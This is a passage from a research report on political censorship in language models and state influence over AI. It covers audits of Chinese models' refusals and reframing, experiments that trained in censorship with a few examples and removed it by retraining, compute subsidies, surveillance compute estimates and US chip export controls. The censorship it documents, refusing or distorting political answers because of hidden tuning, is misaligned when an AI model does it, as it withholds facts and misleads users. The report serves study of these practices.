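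This scoring measures agreement with a position as well as censorship. An answer that calls Taiwan's status disputed and takes no side could fail. That may be why the French model Mistral Large 3 scored lower (4 out of 10 in Chinese and 3 in English) than China's MiniMax M2 (5 and 6).

Ko's claims about language are weaker. He writes that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias, but in his table only 12 have different results in Chinese and English. He also suggests that Chinese developers deliberately tune their models to spread propaganda in English, because DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 did worse in English than in Chinese. For Qwen and Kimi the difference was a single question. DeepSeek Chat passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, which Ko reports as statistically significant (p = 0.046). The test he used is unreliable with so few questions, and an exact version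 gives p = 0.125, which is not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a different conflict of interest, since it belongs to a government that competes with China in AI. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, in an evaluation that also found them less capable. The direction of that difference agrees with the academic audits, but the ratio doesn't show how often DeepSeek's models repeat such narratives, and the rate could still be low. CAISI published more scores in December 2025, but they aren't comparable with the earlier ones, so they can't show whether Chinese models were becoming more or less censored.

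The academic audits and Ko's benchmark differ widely in size and method:

| Study | Models | Questions | Languages | Main result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 9 (4 Chinese) | 145, each asked 100 times | Chinese, English | In Chinese, Chinese models refused 10–60%, American ones under 3% | Mostly models from 2023 |
| Noels and colleagues | 14, from Western countries, China and Russia | Requests to describe 2,371 political figures | Six | Censorship mainly suited to the developer's home audience | Treats what most models mention as the standard |
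| Naseh and colleagues | R1, V3 and 6 smaller DeepSeek models | 10,030 prompts | Four | R1 censors political answers even when run locally | Chose the prompts because R1 censored them |
| Qiu and colleagues | DeepSeek R1 | 646 topics, 20 controls | Chinese | 1.9% blocked, about 11% off-topic | Keywords miss propaganda that stays on topic |
| Ko | 17 (6 Chinese) | 10 | Chinese, English | Chinese models passed 0–6 questions out of 10 | Few questions, scored by a Taiwanese legislator |
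| Yang and colleagues | 9 that read images (7 Chinese) | 21,708 trials | Chinese, English | Newer Qwen models reframe more | Experts often disagree about reframing |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 (5 Chinese) | 216 political requests, 12 controls | English; Chinese for Chinese models | Chinese models refuse far more when a request concerns China | Can't identify the cause |

### Political tuning or inherited bias

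Experiments show that language models can inherit bias from their training text. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), the political scientists Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained simple language software separately on Chinese-language Wikipedia and on Baidu Baike, a censored encyclopedia. The software learned very different associations for concepts such as democracy and freedom from each. More recent work by Waight and others, cited by Liu and colleagues, found state-controlled media in the training data of language models and showed that such text can make a model's answers more favourable to the leaders and institutions the text promotes.

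Western models have some of this bias too. The two non-Chinese models that Yang and colleagues tested, from Meta and Mistral, advanced the Chinese government's account in 1.6 percent of their English answers and 6.4 percent of their Chinese ones. Noels and colleagues cite a finding that Western models avoided topics banned in China when questioned in Simplified Chinese, which is used on the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese, which is used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. These developers are unlikely to have tuned their models to suit the Chinese government, so the bias more likely comes from the training text.

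Bias inherited from Chinese training text does not fully explain the censorship. If it were the main cause, Chinese models should censor much less in English. Pan and Xu found that switching to English reduced refusals, but by much less than the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese models also refused far fewer of the less sensitive questions, so general caution or weak technology does not fully explain the refusals either.

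DeepSeek's R1 and V3 allow a more direct comparison, because DeepSeek built R1 on the pre-trained version of V3, so they share most of their early training. V3 censored only 13 percent of the prompts that R1 censored. Choosing prompts that R1 censors exaggerates the difference, but this probably explains little of the gap, because R1 also censored the new questions at high rates. DeepSeek's later training of R1 must have added most of the censorship.

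This kind of training takes very little data. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. It then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores in mathematics and science held up. Qwen is a Chinese model, which may have made the change easier. The result also means a developer could introduce censorship by accident if a few such answers from another company's model got into its training data.

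Evidence of tuning still doesn't establish that a state ordered it. The American models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 23 percent of requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy. Chinese regulators probably didn't ask for that. The models may have classified political organising in China as dangerous for the user, or learned caution from their training text. According to a July 2026 study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, language models refused 34 percent of requests for political criticism involving restrictive countries and 14 percent of those involving permissive ones. That gap could come from legal pressure, companies' own caution or training data.

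Noels and colleagues found censorship in models from every region they tested, including Russia, where they tested GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank. The censorship mostly suited the developer's home audience. This could be because developers follow their own governments' rules, but companies also have commercial reasons to avoid offending people at home. Noels and colleagues acknowledge that they often can't assess whether an omission was deliberate.

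Models from different companies in the same country also differ ideologically. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and measured how favourable the descriptions were. American models differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models aimed at international users differed from those aimed at domestic ones. Developers under the same government evidently have some room to choose their models' ideological leanings.

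For China, the best evidence of state involvement comes from outside the tests. The law requires developers to prevent banned political answers, and regulators enforce it. Pan and Xu quote the internet regulator's account of a campaign between April and July 2025, in which companies such as 360 improved their software's accuracy at blocking politically sensitive content. Given this enforcement, test results that track political sensitivity, and R1's extra censorship, state-required tuning is the most plausible explanation for a large part of the pattern in Chinese models. This evidence doesn't show that a regulator requested any particular answer.

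Pan and Xu also looked for an effect of the 2023 rules. The version of ChatGLM they tested predates the rules and refused much less than the three later Chinese models. But this comparison relies on a single earlier model, whose academic origins might explain the difference.

### Whether retraining removes the censorship

The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer political questions and released the result as R1-1776. The company identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model on 40,000 prompts about them. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their prompts to R1-1776 and found no refusals or standard pro-government answers. They used Perplexity's own service, where hidden instructions could have contributed to the result, but it is still strong evidence that retraining can remove this kind of censorship.

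Removing refusals doesn't make the answers accurate. Naseh and colleagues also got uncensored answers from the original R1 and had GPT-4.1 compare them with R1-1776's. GPT-4.1 judged the original model's answer more accurate in 58 percent of cases. In an answer about the dissident Qin Yongmin, R1-1776 wrongly called him a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform. The original R1 evidently had a lot of information that it normally withheld, so its failure to answer was often due to its later training rather than gaps in its knowledge.

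Censorship can also largely disappear when a company trains other models on a censored model's answers. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, to imitate R1. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored only 0.15 to 0.30 percent of the prompts that R1 had censored, although Ko cites them for the claim that R1's censorship passes to the smaller models. Most of the examples were probably about subjects such as mathematics and programming, where there was nothing to censor.

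These results concern refusals and standard answers, which are easy to recognise. Subtle reframing may survive when a company adapts a Chinese model to summarise news, because the company might never ask it about Xinjiang during testing.

### Effects on what users believe

The audits measure models' answers, and much less is known about how those answers affect readers. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, cites evidence in its introduction that text written by language models can shift people's political attitudes about as much as arguments written by humans. An effect on beliefs is therefore plausible, but a refusal or a missing fact is different from a persuasive message, and people in such experiments may pay more attention than someone asking a chatbot a quick question.

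The effect probably depends on how much the user already knows. Pan and Xu point out that people who ask about banned subjects to test a chatbot will learn little from its refusal, while someone who wants basic facts may not get them. Users can also run into censorship on subjects that seem harmless. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription praising Mao Zedong is nearby.

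Yang and colleagues fear that reframing misleads users. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people who know little about an event to ask either the original R1 or a retrained version about it. A week later, they could ask participants what happened and whether they had checked the model's answer anywhere else.

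## Public money for chips and computing, and the control it buys

The private hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's research, but DeepSeek's models still follow the Chinese state's rules on political speech because the law requires it. So a government doesn't need to subsidise a developer to control what its chatbot writes. But public money could give rulers other power over the industry. A state that owns shares may be able to appoint directors, and one that hands out computing time can choose who gets it, set conditions or threaten to withdraw it. There is much better evidence that governments have these powers than that they have used them against opponents.

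### China's funds, vouchers and cheap electricity

*Full Stack* (2025), by the American think tank RAND, describes Chinese state support at every level of the AI industry, from chips to applications. That support includes an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. A separate national fund for chip makers raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for its third round in May 2024, and the finance ministry is the largest shareholder.

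Private companies spend on a similar or larger scale. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, about six times the size of the AI fund, which is worth about 60 billion yuan. Some chip makers now earn more than the state could easily give them. *A股半年报全景扫描 AI如何成为业绩增长核心引擎* (王, 2026) reports that the memory maker CXMT made a profit of 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than the whole AI fund, after losing 2.3 billion a year earlier. CXMT attributes the change to rising demand for computing and a worldwide shortage of memory. But the city of Hefei helped found the company and financed it through years of losses, so today's profits don't show that it could have done without the state.

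Sums like these are hard to compare with the size of the whole industry. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reports an official estimate of about $177 billion for the industry, while RAND puts Beijing's target for 2030 at $100 billion. Either the industry is far ahead of schedule or the two figures count different things. Applications make up 55 percent of the official estimate, and the line between an AI application and ordinary software is often unclear.

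Local governments also invest through their own venture funds. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), Beraja, Peng and colleagues found that Chinese state funds spread their money more widely across the country than private funds did. The state funds chose firms with weaker records, but those firms later grew faster than the ones private funds had backed. Private investors often invested in firms after the state had, which suggests that a state fund can influence which firms attract private money. The study measured investment and growth, so it doesn't show that officials rewarded political loyalty.

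The best-documented link between money and control in China is a very small state investment in ByteDance. In April 2021 a company set up by three state bodies, one of them a fund under the internet regulator, bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. ByteDance says the arrangement affects only its services in China. It is hard to know what the director has changed, because ByteDance had to censor those services anyway.

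With compute vouchers, a city pays part of an approved company's bill for renting time in a data centre. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan for them in 2025. Guizhou province instead gives one-time cash awards of up to 5 million yuan for AI applications that meet its criteria (Yang and Liu, 2025, *Guizhou to fund large AI model applications with one-time awards*). Officials could use such schemes to favour police suppliers, or to drop a company that had embarrassed them. This is an inference from how the schemes work, and it is more plausible for a start-up that can't pay its computing bill than for Alibaba.

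Electricity subsidies come with a more explicit condition. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several provinces, including Gansu and Guizhou, were cutting large data centres' power bills by up to half, but only if they used Chinese chips. The condition is evidently meant to help Chinese chip makers. It gives the state influence over what hardware a company buys, but doesn't restrict what the company computes.

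China is also building a National Integrated Computing Network, which RAND says will pool capacity in public and private data centres. Its operator will need to know which customers are using which machines and could give that list to the police, though it wouldn't necessarily see the customers' data. So far, any political use of the network is inferred, and some state computing clearly has a different purpose. In Sichuan, a hydropower company has a model that forecasts river flow and detects faults in solar equipment, supported by its own computing centre, according to Xinhua's *China unveils first AI operation model for large-scale clean energy base* (2026).

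### Gulf funds and the officials who run them

In the Gulf, the same person can be in charge of both national security and AI investment. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs G42, the country's main AI company, and MGX, an AI investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Humain's chief executive said in 2025 that the company planned a $10 billion venture fund.

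Owners like these make it difficult to compare public and private spending. The clearest private figure comes from a foreign company, Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that its spending in the Emirates would total $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029, including $1.5 billion for a stake in G42. That stake gave Microsoft's president a seat on G42's board, so a foreign supplier also gained some influence over the Emirati company.

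G42 is building Stargate UAE, a data centre that will draw 1 gigawatt of power, as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Sheikh Tahnoon clearly has the authority to offer some of G42's own capacity to the security services, but his two jobs don't show whether he has done so. He would have less freedom with machines that American companies operate, particularly if American chip licences set conditions on their use.

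Gulf money also goes into AI companies abroad. RAND uses OpenAI's Stargate project, worth $100 billion to $500 billion, as its example of private investment in the United States, but the Gulf investor MGX was one of the project's four initial equity funders. A shareholder of this kind usually can't read users' conversations or dictate a model's answers, but it may have influence if the company hopes for more money. In a July 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, which Wired published, Dario Amodei explained why the company would seek Gulf investment and worried that the implicit promise of future funding could give the investors "soft power". The memo is good evidence that a developer took the risk seriously, but not that an investor had used this power.

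### American grants and European supercomputers

The United States has mostly subsidised chip factories. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, less than half the lower figure for Stargate. In August 2025 the government took about 10 percent of Intel's shares in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had already promised the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions.

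The events before the deal are better evidence than its terms that a president can put pressure on a company that depends on grants. On 7 August President Trump publicly called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his past investments in China. Tan met Trump a few days later, the two sides announced the deal on 22 August, and Tan kept his job. Intel had a strong reason to cooperate, since much of the money was still unpaid. The episode has no clear connection to surveillance or to restrictions on AI models' output.

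American researchers can also apply for computing time through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that the National Science Foundation launched in 2024 with other agencies and technology companies. An administration could steer that time away from research it dislikes, such as audits of immigration software. It could do the same with research grants, so control over computing time adds little to its power unless the researchers can't get computing elsewhere.

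In the European Union, a joint body of the Commission and participating countries runs supercomputers that start-ups and small companies can apply to use for free. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €20 billion for four "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. At the same time France announced €109 billion in largely private AI investment, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates. Applicants for the EU supercomputers must describe their projects, so the administrators have records of what people want to compute. Participating governments also control part of the capacity. A government that was weakening its courts and press could try to reserve its share for friendly companies, though this would be harder with machines that other governments help to run.

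| Instrument | Public sum | Private spending nearby | Power on record | Political use still inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: AI and chip funds | $8.2 billion; about $47 billion | Alibaba: 380 billion yuan over three years | State shareholding; a board seat at ByteDance through a similar fund | Rewarding loyal companies |
| China: vouchers and cheap power | Shanghai: 600 million yuan in vouchers | As above | Officials approve recipients; discounts require Chinese chips | Excluding companies that offend |
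| Gulf: state AI companies | Humain: planned $10 billion venture fund | Microsoft: $15.2 billion in the Emirates | Senior rulers chair the companies | Capacity for security services |
| United States: chip grants | $39 billion | Stargate: $100–500 billion, partly Gulf money | Intel shares; public pressure on its chief executive | Pressure over AI content or surveillance |
| European Union: public computing | €20 billion planned | France: €109 billion, partly Gulf money | Public bodies allocate computing time | Favouring friendly companies |

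### How many chips it takes to monitor a country

A subsidy matters less for repression if the computing that repression needs is already cheap. Suppose a government wants a language model to read every public post in a large country, a billion a day. Each post has 100 tokens, the short fragments of text that a model processes, so the model reads 10¹¹ tokens a day. A fairly small model has 7 billion parameters, and reading one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition:

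10⁹ posts × 100 tokens × 7 × 10⁹ parameters × 2 operations = 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a day

A chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so a workload of about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a day would need about 54 chips. The assumed speed is roughly 30 percent of the advertised maximum of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which leaves room for inefficiency. At about $30,000 each, 54 chips would cost $1.6 million, before servers, power and staff.

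Real systems would need more chips than this. People post more in the evening, and keeping up with three times the average rate would take about 160 chips. The estimate also assumes that the model generates almost no text. If it generated 1,000 tokens of reasoning about every post, it would process 11 times as many tokens and need about 600 chips at the same efficiency. It would probably need several times more than that, because generating text uses a chip less efficiently than reading it. Software could reduce the work by discarding duplicates and advertisements first.

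Video takes far more computing than text. If a model examines one frame a second from each camera, and each frame becomes 250 tokens, one camera produces 21.6 million tokens a day. That equals 216,000 posts of 100 tokens each.

| Task | 7-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| A billion posts a day | 54 chips | 540 chips |
| 60,000 cameras, Hong Kong's target for 2028 | 700 chips | 7,000 chips |
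| A million cameras | 11,700 chips | 117,000 chips |
| 100 million cameras | 1.2 million chips | 12 million chips |

These numbers are for a general model that interprets everything in the picture. Face recognition needs far less computing. A government could also reduce the computing it needs by running the general model only when a simpler program detects a crowd.

A sales document from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that analyses online opinion, gives a rough check on the scale of real monitoring. In the document, which Vanderbilt University has published, GoLaxy told officials that its system collected material from 8 million sources and monitored 9.66 million Twitter users. From these and 180,000 users in Hong Kong, it claimed to have picked out more than 3,000 leading participants in arguments over two political events, one of them Hong Kong's national security law. It also listed the Ministry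 of State Security among its users and said its team had more than 50 people. Companies exaggerate in sales documents, but monitoring on the claimed scale would be easily affordable with today's models. If each Twitter user posted ten times a day, a 7-billion-parameter model could read all the posts on about five chips.

Text monitoring on this scale therefore doesn't need a national computing programme or the newest chips. The police would run out of officers' time long before they ran out of computing power. If the model wrongly flagged only one post in 1,000, it would produce a million false alarms a day. Checking them at a minute each would take about 2,100 officers working eight-hour days.

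At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, Stargate UAE's 1 gigawatt could power 500,000 chips, enough to read the billion posts thousands of times over. Training advanced models and selling access to them is a much better explanation for a data centre of that size, so the size is not evidence of a plan for surveillance. Large subsidies matter more for continuous video analysis, or for a state that wants to train its own leading model and avoid depending on a foreign supplier.

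### Xinhua's AI assistant for officials

Xinhua Yudian, or "Xinhua lexicon", is a state-owned, politically tuned AI assistant for political news and official documents. The state news agency Xinhua directs the project, and its listed subsidiary, Xinhuanet, runs it. The assistant's purpose is "learning, researching, and disseminating" Xi Jinping's political thought, according to a Reuters report on Xinhuanet's stock exchange filings carried by Malay Mail (2026).

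The project has a budget of 1.12 billion yuan (about $165 million), but little of this looks like a subsidy. Xinhuanet will use 741 million yuan it had raised for other projects and pay the remaining 381 million itself, according to UDN's *AI浪潮下滿足中共黨政機關需求 新華網斥資52億打造「新華語典」*, which summarises the June 2026 feasibility study. Xinhuanet's *关于使用闲置募集资金进行现金管理的进展公告* (2026) traces the 741 million yuan to the company's 2016 share sale. The money was left over from four projects, including one to analyse government data. Private shareholders may therefore be helping to pay for spreading the leader's ideas.

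Taxpayers could still end up paying much of the bill, through the government bodies that buy the service. In the study, Xinhuanet forecasts that it will recover its investment in 4.17 years and earn an annual return of about 20 percent. It plans to sell the new service to its existing clients, which include more than 20,000 government clients, along with 10,000 businesses and 1,500 universities and research institutes. If the forecast is right, the project would pay for itself from demand that the political system creates, because officials need to quote Xi correctly. However, Xinhuanet had a reason to make the project look profitable to its shareholders.

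Control over the project is easier to document than the source of the money. Xinhua owned 51 percent of Xinhuanet directly until 2025, when it moved the shares to a holding company without payment. 新华投控's *新华网股份有限公司收购报告书* (2025) confirms that Xinhua remains the ultimate controller. The Party also has a formal role in the company's investments. Xinhuanet's *关于全资子公司新华网创业投资有限公司参与投资新华网智芯（南通）股权投资合伙企业（有限合伙）的公告* (2025) discloses that the standing committee of the company's Party committee approved a 6 million yuan stake in an investment fund. Under the company's rules, neither the board nor the shareholders had to vote on it. Yudian was a bigger decision, and both voted for it in June 2026.

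The project documents are unusually explicit about political control. Taiwan's *Liberty Times* quotes the principle that the AI agent bears the Party's surname and the Party manages it. This adapts Xi's 2016 demand that the state media "bear the Party's surname". At the launch on 26 June, Xinhua's president, Fu Hua, promised to protect "ideological security", according to Xinhua's own report. Xinhuanet's *新华语典，重磅发布！* (2026) claims control over the training text, the model and the way it generates answers. Private developers build in censorship at the same points, but here the owner itself chose the political line and advertises it as a reason to buy.

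Much of what Yudian offers is clerical, such as finding the source of a quotation, drafting official documents and summarising long reports. The Insider's *Агенство «Синьхуа» вложит больше 1 млрд юаней в ИИ-агента* describes a function that checks references to Xi's words in official paperwork. An official who misquotes Xi risks trouble, so the tool could make officials' writing more uniform without changing anyone's opinions. Xinhuanet also offers a customisable public-opinion service. Such services tell officials what people are complaining about online. The launch announcement doesn't describe anyone using the service to identify the people who complain.

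Before Yudian, the internet regulator presented a chatbot trained on Xi's writings in May 2024, according to The Insider. Yudian's much larger budget suggests that Xinhua now sees a market for the idea, but most of the money is still unspent. Xinhuanet had used none of the 741 million yuan by 30 June 2026, four days after the launch, and it expects to finish the project in December 2030. It had put 550 million yuan of leftover share-sale money into bank deposits paying 1.2 percent or less. The whole budget is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the official figure for China's AI industry in 2025.

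A model that officials choose to use also has limited influence on everyone else. A citizen who wants to know what happened in 1989 is more likely to ask DeepSeek or Kimi. The state controls those models' answers through regulation, which costs it much less.

### Whether subsidies add to repression

RAND judges some of China's industrial policy wasteful, citing the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies. It attributes most of the industry's growth to innovation at private firms, though it thinks state support has made them more competitive. The waste is evidence against the idea that public money efficiently gives the state better AI, because chips scattered among half-empty data centres are of little use for training a large model.

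It is weaker evidence against political control. An official who gives chips to a well-connected company may get loyalty in return even if the company leaves them idle. A shortage of chips makes the favour more valuable, and RAND reports that companies already have to ration their computing. Researchers would need records of who applied and who was refused to tell whether officials allocate chips badly because they are rewarding allies or because they are poor judges of AI companies.

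Because private firms are important in AI, a state can achieve only so much by threatening to withdraw money. A company with large commercial revenue can give up a computing voucher, while a university laboratory that lost one might have to close a project. But the company still needs permission to operate, and in China that permission gives the state more control over Alibaba or ByteDance than any subsidy does.

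The main statistical studies of AI and repression don't isolate the effect of compute subsidies. *AI-tocracy* measures police contracts, which give companies customers and data as well as money. The studies of Chinese exports measure sales or transfers of equipment. A comparison of Chinese cities with and without vouchers would be hard to interpret, because a rich city with an ambitious government might introduce vouchers and buy more police software in the same year.

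Public computing can also reduce the power of dominant technology companies. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that a few companies dominate AI because they control the data, computing and talent it needs. It objects to public spending that reinforces their position. By that reasoning, a grant to a dominant company and free computing time for a university have opposite effects, even if they cost the same. Researchers with their own chips can run an open-weight model without its developer's filters and publish which questions it refuses to answer. They are most likely to do so where a minister who dislikes the results can't get the people who allocate the machines to cancel the project.

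## Export controls on chips and on surveillance technology

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Since 2019 it has also restricted sales to Chinese camera and face-recognition companies, for different reasons and under different rules. A rule that slows the training of China's best language models may have no effect on police cameras in Xinjiang, so each kind of control should be judged on separate evidence.

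### What each kind of control restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricts chips mainly according to their speed and destination. It gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers involved

Most data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more need a US licence for export to China, whether the buyer is military or civilian. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also restricts the tools for making advanced chips. Its main stated aim when it introduced these rules in October 2022 was to slow China's military, which could use the chips to design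 weapons and make faster decisions. It also mentioned human rights abuses, but they are not part of the test for whether a chip needs a licence. The announcement of its latest chip rule (BIS, 2026) gives national security as the reason and doesn't mention human rights.

The restrictions on surveillance companies work through the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Officials can add an organisation if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it has acted or may act against American national security or foreign policy interests. In March 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote into the rules that protecting human rights worldwide is one of those interests. Because these restrictions depend on the buyer's conduct, even a slow, cheap chip can need a licence.

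### The first chip rules and their gaps

The 2022 rule covered chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which was as fast as the H100 but had slower links, and sold it to China legally. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, so the rule covered the H800 too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does arithmetic much more slowly but has fast memory, so it suits running models better than training them. In December 2024 BIS restricted sales of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

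In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. Close allies would have faced few limits, while most other countries would have faced caps on their chip imports. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It did not remove most of the rule from the regulations until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

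The US government reversed its policy on the H20 within months. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the chip to China required a licence. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance (TPP).

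### The H200 licences

Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that a rule published in January 2026 set for these sales. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers, an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and Chinese buyers had to follow screening procedures. The chips incurred a 25 percent tariff when they entered the United States on their way to China.

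Nvidia and its competitor AMD applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. As of May 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had approved nearly 880,000, according to licensing data described by Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Alibaba got approval for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. Tencent got approval for all 150,000 of its chips, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025.

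According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), none of the approved chips had shipped as of May. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". His testimony was accurate about how few chips had arrived, but it was a poor guide to how many his agency was willing to let through.

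Chinese companies suggested changes to a draft of the conditions, according to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority. Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, told the committee that Kessler had sent him the draft around early 2026. Teter shared it with Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, then presented their changes to US agencies at Kessler's request. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any of them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

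US chip controls try to keep computing away from one rival, not from autocracies in general. The United States has been more willing to supply advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both of which V-Dem classes as closed autocracies. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on conditions about security and reporting. AsiaOne reports that the department later loosened its controls on the Emirates.

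### Beijing's own limits

The Chinese government has also limited purchases of American chips. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025 and did not let the first H200s in until the summer of 2026. Most of the licensed chips still had to stay in Hong Kong, according to the headline of the Tom's Hardware article *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Officials told companies they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted them to run finished models on Chinese chips. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each.

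CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites two people who say about 600,000 H200 chips are waiting in Hong Kong. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company recorded $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October. In the previous quarter, those sales were less than 1 percent of its data-centre revenue. The two quarters together come to at most about $3.5 billion, or less than $6,000 per chip if 600,000 were sold. An eight-chip H200 server cost around $300,000 in China a year earlier, or about $37,500 per chip. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales, or the chips came from somewhere else, or the count is too high.

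Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why. Chinese companies can still legally buy large quantities of less powerful hardware. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards are worse for training leading models, but they can be used to run chatbots or analyse video.

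### Rented chips and new bills

A Chinese company can avoid importing chips by renting them in another country's data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its rules did not cover this service, because the customer receives only computing power and no goods, software or technology. The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that lawmakers had tried and failed four times in about a year to close this gap.

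A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the remote-access loophole without a new law. Exporters and data-centre operators need a licence if they know their chips will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China or certain other countries, including Russia and Iran. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that the limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Operators that already exceed it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommendation software for shops and social media is exempt.

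DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million, so renting an equivalent cluster would now require a licence. But a developer willing to wait could still train a model of that size below the licensing limit. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training run, which 750 such chips could complete in about five months instead of two. Training today's leading models takes far more computing. Reading a billion social media posts a day needs about 54 chips by the earlier estimate, which is well below the limit.

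The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that it thought existing law did not give it that power.

By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three further measures to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, so its length may depend on the final text. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track chips abroad. The Match Act would restrict more of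 the tools that companies such as ASML sell to China, and would require permission to service restricted machines already there. The bill had not yet passed, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### Smuggling and enforcement

The think tank CNAS estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand banned chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is wide enough to include both a minor leak and a large share of China's supply.

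Prosecutions have uncovered much smaller quantities. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department said a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,300 chips, less than 4 percent of CNAS's median estimate for 2024. Such cases prove that smuggling happens, but they show only the minimum amount.

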